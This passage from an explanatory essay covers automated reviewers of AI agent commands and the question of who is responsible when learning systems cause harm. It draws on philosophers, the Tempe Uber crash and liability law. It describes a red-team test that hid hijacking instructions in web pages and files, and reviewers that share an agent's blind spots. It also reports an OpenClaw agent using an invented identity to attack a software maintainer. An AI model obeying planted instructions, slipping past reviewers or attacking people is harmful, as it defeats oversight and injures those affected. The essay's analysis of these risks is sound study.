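|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Reviewer allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 15 per cent of the dangerous commands that the reviewing program blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. The commands it missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too. Adding a human check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, but would have interrupted the user at every step.

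Two AI systems may make many of the same mistakes. "Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared the answers of many models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, well above chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. People who work separately can also make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students separately write a program to the same specification and ran all the programs on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if the mistakes had been independent.

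Most of the benefit of a reviewer can be lost if the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 2 per cent of tasks and the reviewer misses 10 per cent of harmful actions in tests. If those tests are a good guide, harm gets through in 0.2 per cent of tasks. But if the reviewer misses 60 per cent of this particular agent's mistakes, because the same things mislead both, harm gets through in 1.2 per cent. Testing the reviewer with planted commands doesn't show which case applies, because the agent did not come up with those commands. A fairer test would use the agent's own past mistakes.

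Giving the reviewer different information may help more than choosing a different model. For example, an agent might try to delete a database because somebody labelled it "test" when it held customers' records. A person, the same model or a rival's model would all approve the deletion if they saw only the label, but a reviewer that looked up how many customers used the database that morning would not. Some of Anthropic's improvements give the reviewer this kind of information. Before a command that could discard work, its reviewer now sees whether any work is unsaved.

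The same arithmetic applies to outside tests of such reviewers. A company called Trajectory Labs tried to hijack Claude models, with the reviewer switched on, by hiding instructions in web pages and files. Anthropic reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded, which puts the upper bound on the success rate at 3/720, or about 0.4 per cent. But these were 72 scenarios run ten times each, and repeating a failed trick is weak evidence about whether a new one would work. If each scenario is counted once, the bound is 3/72, or about 4 per cent. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older model, and attacks tuned against the current one might do better.

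Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems in live use. It also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work, against 3 per cent of single commands. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but users evidently read the plans, which come up less often and describe something they care about. An organisation with only an hour of a person's time for review would probably do better to use it on plans rather than single commands.

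## Is anyone responsible when a learning system causes harm?

Tests, audits and reviewers can make harm rarer, but some will still happen. Some philosophers think this can leave a "responsibility gap", where a machine causes harm and nobody meets the usual conditions for being responsible. If they are right, an organisation that names a responsible person may be naming someone who doesn't deserve the blame.

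### Matthias's argument

Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the usual view that responsibility requires knowledge and control. A machine's user gets both from the manual, which describes what the machine will do. A householder is responsible if a candle burns down the house during normal use, because everyone knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no user could have expected it.

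Matthias argues that learning systems break this arrangement:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it.
2. The makers of a learning system do not write its final rules and cannot read them.
3. If the system keeps learning in use, its surroundings change it further, and it has to make mistakes in order to learn.
4. The operator cannot predict the system either, and often cannot supervise it, because it is too fast or has information the operator lacks.
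5. So when it causes harm, neither the maker nor the operator is responsible, and nobody else is.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum overall, but could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait. Matthias accepts that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

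He also considers human verification, in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer. An expert could check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the designers built the software for places without one. He says nobody would need the machine if every machine came with an expert. His argument holds for a remote clinic, but hospitals with plenty of radiologists also use such software, as in the Swedish screening trial.

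The argument depends on how much a person must foresee to be responsible. The manufacturer could not foresee this wait, but it could foresee that some people would wait too long. Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But people are often to blame for a risk without knowing whom it will harm. A restaurant owner who never checks the fridge is at fault when a customer falls ill, even if the owner could not have predicted which customer it would be.

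In the remaining cases, everyone took reasonable care. Such cases also occur without machine learning. In Matthias's own example, a technician on Earth remotely controls an ordinary Mars vehicle and loses it in a sandstorm because the picture is poor and signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. Learning systems might make such cases much more common, which would be a serious problem but not a new kind of problem.

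Matthias thinks people cannot realistically give up learning systems, because tasks such as traffic control and planetary exploration are too complicated for simpler programs. His argument is less convincing for lending or welfare, where officials worked without learning systems for decades and someone chose to adopt them. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

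### Sparrow's war crime

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to weapons and drew a stronger conclusion. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A person who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers whom a court could try instead:

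- **The programmers.** They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong target, and they do not control what it learns later. Sparrow compares them to the parents of children who have left home.
- **The commanding officer.** An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land off target. But this weapon chooses its own targets, and the more the choice belongs to the machine, the less fair it is to punish the officer for it.
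- **The machine.** Punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer, and whose suffering would trouble people if it turned out to be innocent.

Sparrow adds the moral premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Armies owe their enemies at least this much respect, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. If a weapon typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible, using it is wrong.

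He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commander to fully control but too young to be responsible themselves. The comparison also helps his critics. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of conscripting children under 15 and using them to fight. He was responsible for putting them on the battlefield, whoever was to blame for each killing. An officer who deploys an unpredictable weapon might be responsible in the same way.

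Sparrow accepts that requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while. He expects armies to abandon this requirement, because combat is getting too fast, enemies can jam the radio link, and a country that requires approval will lose to one that doesn't. Even while the requirement lasts, it may not settle who is responsible. If a fighter pilot fires at an aircraft because software wrongly marked it as hostile, it is unclear how much of the responsibility belongs to the pilot.

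### Testing the replies on a refused benefit

Suppose a benefits office uses a model that learned from past claims. The model refuses a disability allowance to a woman who qualifies, and she loses her flat before she wins her appeal. The office had tested the model and knew that it wrongly refused about 2 per cent of eligible people, slightly fewer than its staff had. Nobody was careless, so it is debatable whether anyone is to blame.

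Matthias would say that nobody is responsible, since nobody could have predicted this refusal. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) defend a newer version of this pessimism in *No One to Blame*. They argue that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability impossible, however hard people try, for as long as the arrangement lasts. They drew on earlier research and 27 interviews with AI professionals to identify 20 conditions that prevent accountability, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. One OpenClaw agent, using an invented human identity, attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code, and nobody could identify its operator.

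That is a real failure, but it doesn't show that nobody was responsible. A hit-and-run driver is responsible even if the police never find him. Requiring operators to register their agents might have been enough to identify this one. The woman who lost her flat, by contrast, knows exactly which office refused her.

*Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) describes a more useful test from Johannes Himmelreich. He thinks a gap exists only if something with minimal agency acts, nobody is responsible for what it does, and a human who did the same thing would be. If a caseworker had refused the claim because of an understandable mistake, she might owe the woman an apology, but few people would blame her. Replacing her with a model therefore has not removed anyone who would have been to blame.

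The caseworker would be to blame if she had refused the claim because of the woman's foreign name. A model that learned the same prejudice from old decisions could therefore create a responsibility gap. Himmelreich argued in 2019 that commanders can have enough control over autonomous weapons to be responsible for the harm they do. A director who chose the model and could have withdrawn it is in a similar position. The case for a gap is strongest when reasonable tests would not have revealed the prejudice, because it is then hard to blame the director for it.

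Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. According to Da Silva, Tigard thinks other practices, such as giving reasons, can deal with some of the cases where nobody seems accountable. The benefits office could explain the refusal, pay what it owes, apologise and correct the model. This is a good answer if the office can find out why the model refused her. If it can't, it can still explain why it chose the model, but she asked why she was refused.

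Peter Königs, as summarised in *Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023), finds it unclear when responsibility gaps occur and why they would matter morally. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap need not be a problem. Suppose the woman receives her money, compensation for the flat, reasons and an apology. She may still want someone to blame, but it is not obvious that she is owed one when nobody did wrong. The office also doesn't need blame to make it careful if it must pay for every wrongful refusal. Königs's doubt that gaps matter is harder to accept in Sparrow's case, where the soldiers' relatives would not regard compensation as a substitute for a trial.

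Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke propose that users should be accountable for the harm a system causes. In their view, society lets someone act freely only if they can respect other people's rights and face punishment for violating them. A machine cannot do this, so it acts on a right borrowed from whoever uses it to pursue their own goals. Here the user is the benefits office, since the caseworker is not pursuing goals of her own. This gives the woman a clear place to take her complaint. But by accountability they mean deserving blame or punishment, and an office that took every reasonable precaution does not seem to deserve either. They have a better case for making the user pay compensation and explain what happened.

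### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio (2021), writing with Giulio Mecacci, argued that people were using one name for several problems. They distinguish four gaps, all of which could appear at the benefits office:

| Gap | What is missing | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to understand and explain what they and others did | The caseworker cannot say why she sent the refusal |
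| Public accountability | Citizens' ability to get reasons from public bodies | The woman cannot find out why she lost her claim |
| Active responsibility | Awareness, among those who build and run a system, of their duty to prevent harm | Developers may think that protecting claimants is somebody else's job |

This list is helpful because the remedies differ. Better explanations could help the caseworker and the woman, and training could help the developers, but neither would give us someone to blame. A named person who can understand the model would also mainly help with explanations. She would deserve blame only if she had done something wrong.

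Da Silva objects that only some of these are responsibility gaps. He reserves the term for a mismatch between how much responsibility people feel someone must bear and how much the leading theories can assign to anyone. Solving the other problems would leave this mismatch in place. The dispute is partly about words, but it also matters in practice. An office that published clear explanations could claim to have closed "the responsibility gap" without addressing the woman's complaint that nobody had paid for her flat.

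### Too many responsible people

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that harm from AI usually leaves too many responsible people rather than too few. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, not blame.

He proposes a sufficient condition: a person must answer for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. She need not have done anything wrong, which is why he calls this answerability "strict". Unlike strict liability, it requires her to give an account, not to pay or be punished.

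Kiener's main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. Every driver is obliged to guard against such accidents, and this driver has caused one, so he must answer for it. It would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he was taking care, even if all he can say is that he did his best and failed.

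To explain why, Kiener borrows the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver had a reason to keep pedestrians safe, and answering to the family is now part of the next best thing he can do. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as a proof. The philosopher David Shoemaker says the driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect his judgement.

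With AI, many people can meet Kiener's condition at once. In one of his cases, Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, and Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The software mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road, the tyres slip, and the car crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must both answer for the whole crash. Any testers, designers and regulators who contributed would also be answerable, and Carol and Dan would remain so, although someone who contributed more may have a stronger duty.

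At the benefits office, the developer, the tester, the official who set the cut-off and the caseworker who sent the letter would probably all have to answer. Kiener calls this a dilemma because the woman cannot realistically question everyone who contributed, but picking out only a few of them would be arbitrary and unfair. He suggests that people could resolve this by volunteering to take responsibility, because others may then hold them answerable without treating them unfairly.

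On Kiener's view, a person can also answer for a system without understanding how it works, just as the driver can answer to the parents without a detailed account of how the accident happened. But some answers of this kind explain little. A caseworker who says that she followed the procedure and is sorry has arguably answered in Kiener's sense, even though the woman still does not know why she lost her claim.

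The condition may also include too many people. A worker who made one of the lorry's tyres contributed to the journey and had a duty to guard against accidents by making sound tyres. If the tyre worked perfectly, few people would think she owes the parents an explanation. The lorry driver is a persuasive example partly because he was so directly involved, whereas many people behind a large AI model are more like the tyre worker.

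Someone who accepts all this might still say that a gap in blame remains. Kiener replies by asking why people would still need blame once they had a fair system of answering for harm, and adds that blame is appropriate if an investigation finds fault. One reason to want more than this system is that an office could train its staff to apologise well and go on refusing the same people.

### Tracking and tracing

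Others try to prevent the gap by keeping systems under "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons, and by 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Most participants like the idea, but they have never agreed on a definition, and it is not part of international humanitarian law.

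Different parties also use different terms to stress their own priorities, and the United States has criticised the phrase as subjective and ambiguous, as Liu and Xu report. A rule that an officer must be involved in every attack requires less than a rule that an officer must control it, because an officer who only passes on the software's list of targets is involved in the attack without controlling it.

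Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in 2018. As Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, set it out, control is meaningful if a system meets two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different.
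- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to be morally responsible for it.

A manager at the benefits office might sign off the model's refusals but be unable to understand the model or change it. If she comes to believe that recently bereaved people should get more time to send in their documents, the model will go on refusing them, so it does not track her reasons. It might still track the minister's reasons, if the minister could change the policy and have the supplier retrain the model.

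Tracing fails for the manager too, because she does not understand what the model can do. It might succeed for an engineer at the supplier who knows where the model is unreliable and accepts responsibility for it. The office's system could then be under meaningful human control, but not the manager's, and naming her as responsible would direct the woman to the wrong person. To put the manager in control, the office would have to teach her where the model tends to go wrong and give her the power to suspend it or change its rules. She would not have to reproduce its calculations, because tracing requires her to understand what the system can do, not every step it takes.

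Tracking is harder to judge, because people's reasons conflict and the two conditions do not specify whose reasons count. If a minister wants to cut spending, a model that refuses too many claims may be tracking the minister's reasons very well, so a system can be under meaningful human control and still be unjust.

A system can also respond to someone's narrow reasons and miss the broader ones. Baum and colleagues imagine a professor whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. It might schedule every meeting correctly and still send a journalist her group's unpublished results. She cannot approve each message without losing the time the agent saves. They propose that she set rules and limits beforehand, such as when the agent must ask her, and review its work afterwards. She would then be strictly answerable for the harm it does, because she had the chance to take precautions. Who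 must answer is much clearer here than in Kiener's car crash, although the agent's developers may have to answer as well.

### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that responsibility for some outcomes cannot be allocated to individuals at all. They treat responsibility as shares divided among the people and AI agents involved, and lay down four axioms:

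1. **Attributability:** only those whose actions affected the outcome can have a share.
2. **Foreseeability bound:** nobody's share can exceed the probability that they could have assigned to the outcome, given what they knew and did.
3. **Non-vacuity:** at least one share must be more than trivial.
4. **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that contain both people and AI agents. In the paper's hospital example, a diagnostic program informs a treatment program, which advises a doctor, and the doctor's updates go back to the diagnostic program. Each AI agent gets an autonomy score between 0 and 1, which is how often it takes actions a human would not approve, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's. A is the lowest score in the loop, and n is the total number of people and AI agents in it.

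The authors argue that, for outcomes that arise only from the loop, no member's foresight can exceed 1 − A. By the foreseeability bound, no share can exceed it either, so the shares add up to at most n(1 − A). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible when

A > 1 − 1/n

With three members, the threshold is about 0.67. If A is 0.7, each share is at most 0.3 and the total at most 0.9, which leaves at least 10 per cent of the responsibility with nobody. The proof does not need the non-vacuity axiom. It applies only where there is a loop, so it does not cover a benefits model that decides a claim once and never reacts to what staff do next.

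Part of the argument seems to be wrong, because foresight also depends on how common an outcome is. If a system refuses 95 per cent of applicants, anyone can predict a refusal with 95 per cent confidence, however independent the software is. An appendix to the paper includes a term for this, but the main proof leaves it out. The theorem therefore needs a further assumption, that the outcome is hard to predict from its frequency alone.

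No real organisation has to accept the foreseeability bound in this form. Suppose a driver who reads messages at the wheel has a one in 10,000 chance of killing someone on a given trip. If he kills someone, the bound would limit his share of the responsibility to 0.01 per cent. Courts ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen that kind of harm and taken precautions, and by that standard he can be fully to blame. The bound produces responsibility gaps for rare accidents even when no AI is involved.

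Completeness is questionable too, because it assumes that responsibility is a fixed amount to be divided among people. Kiener rejects this assumption. If two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each is fully responsible for the death. Many legal systems also let a victim recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers. Organisations have to divide the cost of compensation, but an insurance contract can do that without measuring anyone's foresight. Even attributability is stricter than ordinary practice, since a chief executive may have to answer for a decision in which she played no part.

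The axioms also allow AI agents to have shares of responsibility. In the hospital example, the lowest score is 0.175, well below the threshold, so a legitimate allocation exists by the paper's test. But the loop contains only one human, whose share can be at most 0.825, so the remaining 0.175 would have to go to the two programs. Anyone who thinks that machines cannot be responsible would find a gap even in this example.

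The authors tested the theorem on 3,000 simulated groups and found no exceptions, but they say this checks only the model's internal consistency. They also accept that the impossibility disappears if a group can be responsible collectively. If it can't, an organisation above the threshold has to reduce the software's autonomy, leave some responsibility unallocated, or break the axioms about causation and foresight. The authors describe one way to break them, which is to name a single human overseer and assign responsibility to that person even if nothing they did affected the outcome.

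## Can a person be made responsible by being named in advance?

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, argue that it can be fair to hold one person responsible whatever they did, even though this sounds like scapegoating, if the person agrees to it beforehand. They were answering Sparrow, who thought a court could not fairly punish anyone for a war crime that an autonomous weapon committed.

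### "Blank check" responsibility

Champagne and Tonkens propose that a president, general or other person of high standing accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever the weapons do. They call this "blank check" responsibility because the person signs without knowing how much they will have to answer for. Signing would be a condition of holding the office, and the person would get the office's prestige in return. Champagne and Tonkens don't endorse the weapons, and they argue that the weapons shouldn't be deployed if nobody is willing to sign.

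They support the proposal with two analogies. People who give informed consent to join medical research accept some of the responsibility for the risks. A ship's captain accepts blame for what the officers do, even if nothing the captain did led to it, because that comes with the job.

The first analogy is weak because a research volunteer gives up a complaint about harm to herself, while a general who signs accepts liability for harm to other people, who have agreed to nothing. The second is closer, but a captain can train, watch and discipline the crew. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander is responsible for crimes by troops only if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps. That rule depends on fault, so it offers little support for making someone responsible in advance for whatever happens.

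There is also the practical argument that a general who could go to prison has a strong reason to test the weapons first. *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (Champagne, 2025) extends this argument to companies, claiming that they will put safety first only if they publicly accept real consequences before releasing a system, because afterwards they can point out that they didn't cause the particular act. This may well be right about incentives, but an unfair threat, such as jailing the general's children, would also make the general careful.

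### Why agreeing to blame is not enough

Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, argues that nobody can make themselves blameworthy by declaring it. To blame someone is to hold that they did something wrong without justification or excuse. Suppose a commander signs a statement taking responsibility for a weapon, takes every reasonable precaution, and the weapon still kills civilians. She has done nothing wrong, and her signature doesn't change that, just as announcing that you deserve hatred doesn't make hatred fitting. If she was careless, people can blame her for the carelessness whether or not she signed. Kiener thinks the same applies to punishment, because a criminal sentence also expresses blame.

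The second half of this argument seems too quick. A swimmer who reads a novel while a stranger drowns out of sight has usually done nothing wrong, but a lifeguard on duty who does the same has. The lifeguard is to blame for not watching, and she had to watch only because she took the job. Accepting a role can therefore matter even when there is fault, because it creates the duty that the person later breaks. But accepting the role doesn't make a careful lifeguard blameworthy when someone drowns.

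Champagne and Tonkens could reply that criminal law sometimes convicts people without proof of fault. Kiener answers that such offences are usually minor, carry little stigma, and put the cost of a dangerous activity on those who profit from it. A conviction for massacring prisoners is serious and stigmatizing, and the commander is fighting for her country rather than for profit.

A commander's consent might make strict criminal liability fairer, but she gives it only once, when she takes the post, and she cannot know then which atrocities she will have to answer for. If the army let her decide separately for each deployment or incident, she would have more control, but she might refuse, and then nobody would be liable. Kiener concludes that the proposal cannot both give commanders a fair choice and guarantee that someone accepts the blame.

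### Taking answerability

Kiener proposes that people take on answerability instead. Someone who does this becomes obliged to explain what happened, and often also to apologise, find out how the victims are doing and try to prevent a repeat. People can take on answerability before or after the harm.

Kiener compares taking responsibility to making a promise. If a man promises to help a friend move house, the friend gains some control over him, because she can hold him to the promise or release him from it. Kiener argues that victims have a similar interest in being *owed* an explanation and in deciding whether to insist on it. A company that explains as a courtesy can stop whenever it likes, whereas victims who are owed an explanation have a say in what happens next and know whom to ask. Blame doesn't give them this, since a court could imprison a general without the dead soldiers' families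 ever learning why the weapon attacked.

Only people involved in developing or using the system can take answerability for it. An outsider, such as a newly hired press officer, couldn't explain much, and the victims might find the offer insulting. The best candidates are people who were close to the harm and whose contribution mattered.

One objection is that people may not volunteer to be answerable. Kiener replies that an employer can make answerability a condition of a job, which is fairer than requiring employees to accept blame because the burden is much lighter. Another objection is that the victims' needs might already oblige someone to explain, which would make volunteering pointless. He answers that wanting someone to have an obligation doesn't create one. A neighbour may badly want somebody to be obliged to paint his house, but nobody is. Even where an obligation already exists,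 taking it on openly can make it more definite.

A sceptic could say that accepting responsibility in advance is just ordinary promising, but that would strengthen the proposal, because everyone already accepts that promises bind. A hospital director, for example, can promise to investigate every serious error and meet the family. In Kiener's later view, contributors to a harm must often answer for it anyway, so naming one of them would mainly spare the victims from having to pursue all the others.

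### The moral crumple zone

The person an organisation names may have little control over the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator instead protects the technology, by absorbing the blame. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, this can happen by accident or on purpose.

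One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought there was too much water in the reactor and cut the emergency supply. Cutting it made the accident worse, but they did so partly because the panel misled them.

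Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Investigators could reasonably identify their errors. But the automation had done the flying that would have kept them in practice, and it switched off when they most needed that practice.

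These operators did make mistakes, so a person in a moral crumple zone need not be innocent. The unfairness can be that they receive too much of the blame compared with the people who designed the panel or the training.

### The crash in Tempe

The best-documented recent case is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit her at 39 miles per hour. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to watch the road and take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs what the software did:

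| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | It reclassified her as an unknown object and assumed that she was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | It switched back and forth between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | It reclassified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as unknown again, partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
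| 1.2 | It recognised that a collision was imminent and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer |

Every time the classification changed, the software stopped using its record of where Herzberg had been, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing. Its designers also hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

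Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the driver time to take over, but the software did not warn the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, not just to reduce the impact.

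Uber had also set the car to switch off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

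Vasquez was looking down for about five of the last six seconds. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Records showed that her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data did not support this. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers later said she was reading work messages on a company phone and the programme was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat.

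An attentive driver could probably have prevented the death. The car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop, so a driver who braked within 3.5 seconds of the radar's first detection would have stopped in time, although the car was coming out of a bend at first, which would have used up some of those seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

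Uber had made inattention more likely. Until the autumn of 2017, two employees rode in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Each car had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Over about ten months, the recordings they did check showed 18 drivers breaking the rule against phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode and had received an award for her performance.

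The NTSB gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with automation complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. A finding of probable cause does not assign blame or legal liability.

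### Who faced charges

The local prosecutor's office passed the charging decision to another county because it had worked with Uber. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), gave this reason in a letter and concluded that there was no basis for criminal liability on Uber's part. Polk didn't explain that conclusion, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) points out. Meyer (2019) reported in Fortune that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

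In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that, with one employee in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when".

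Both were partly right. Vasquez bore some responsibility, since she could see the road, had a working brake pedal and had accepted a job that consisted of watching. But people are bad at watching an automated system that rarely fails, as the NTSB stresses, and Uber chose to rely on one person doing so for hours. The case looks like a moral crumple zone because she alone took the criminal blame, even though some of the fault lay with people who had more control over the test programme. The decision not to charge Uber may still have been legally correct, because prosecuting a company requires more than showing that it was badly run.

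### How people divide the blame

Experiments suggest that the public also tends to blame a machine less than a person when both have made mistakes. In "Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes" (2020), Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. The Tempe crash fits the second pattern, with the software as the main driver.

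People don't always blame a machine less than a person. "Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI" (2021), by Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha, reports two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 people. Participants blamed an AI and a human about equally for the same task and expected both to justify their decisions, but they held humans more responsible for what should happen in future. A machine may therefore escape the most blame when a person is close enough to share it, as a designated overseer is.

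Jurors may also punish a checker for disagreeing with a machine that turns out to be right. Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues tested this in "Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists" (2025). They asked 1,334 American adults to imagine a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The share who sided with the patient depended on what the AI had found:

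| | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56% | 65% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| AI had flagged it | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist had little protection when the AI made the same mistake, and the small differences in the second row could be due to chance. The radiologist fared considerably worse when the AI had caught the problem.

In "When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?" (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice and the patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, participants were no more lenient toward doctors who rejected the advice than toward those who accepted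 it.

The participants read short stories and did not deliberate as a jury. Still, the results suggest a problem with naming a checker to make checking more careful, because a checker who fears being sued has a reason to go along with the machine, particularly when it raises an alarm or suggests the usual treatment.

### Who signed and who had control

One way to protect operators is to make fault depend on what they could actually do. The legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta proposes this for Spain and France in a paper that Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) summarises. She argues that a signature doesn't establish control, and that a person has effective control only with:

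- access to the relevant information;
- an understanding of how the system functions;
- a real possibility of contradicting it;
- effective power to intervene.

A court would then ask whether the person had used that control. A benefits manager who signs refusals from a model she neither understands nor can overrule would fail the test, so her signature alone would not make her liable. Vasquez would probably pass most of it, so the test would not excuse her. Her understanding is the most debatable part, because she could not see the software's one-second delay at the time.

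The list doesn't mention time, although a person presumably needs some to have a real possibility of contradicting the system. A Social Science Research Council primer, based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory that uses AI agents, lists timely intervention as one of four components of effective oversight. This seems worth adding because the Cigna doctors lacked time.

Silva Urdaneta adds that, to establish liability, the victim must show both that oversight was poor and that this made a difference. When the difference is uncertain, courts in some countries can compensate the victim for a lost chance of avoiding the harm. Suppose a hospital gave a reviewer no time to check, and a proper check would have had a 40 per cent chance of catching the error. If the harm was valued at €100,000, a court might award €40,000. Tests with planted errors could help to estimate that percentage.

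If the operator lacked control, liability does not automatically pass to the company that built or deployed the system. The court must find out who controlled the conditions that mattered. This is fairer than assuming that the biggest company is at fault, but it is expensive for the victim, who may have to investigate three companies to learn which one set a threshold. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns organisations against adding a human to deflect accountability. Silva Urdaneta's test would make that harder, but only when the victim can afford to sue.

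### Compensation without a culprit

Product liability avoids much of this because it depends on whether the product was defective, not on who was careless. The EU revised its rules in 2024. The new rules treat software, including AI, as a product, and they apply to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A victim must show that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused the harm.

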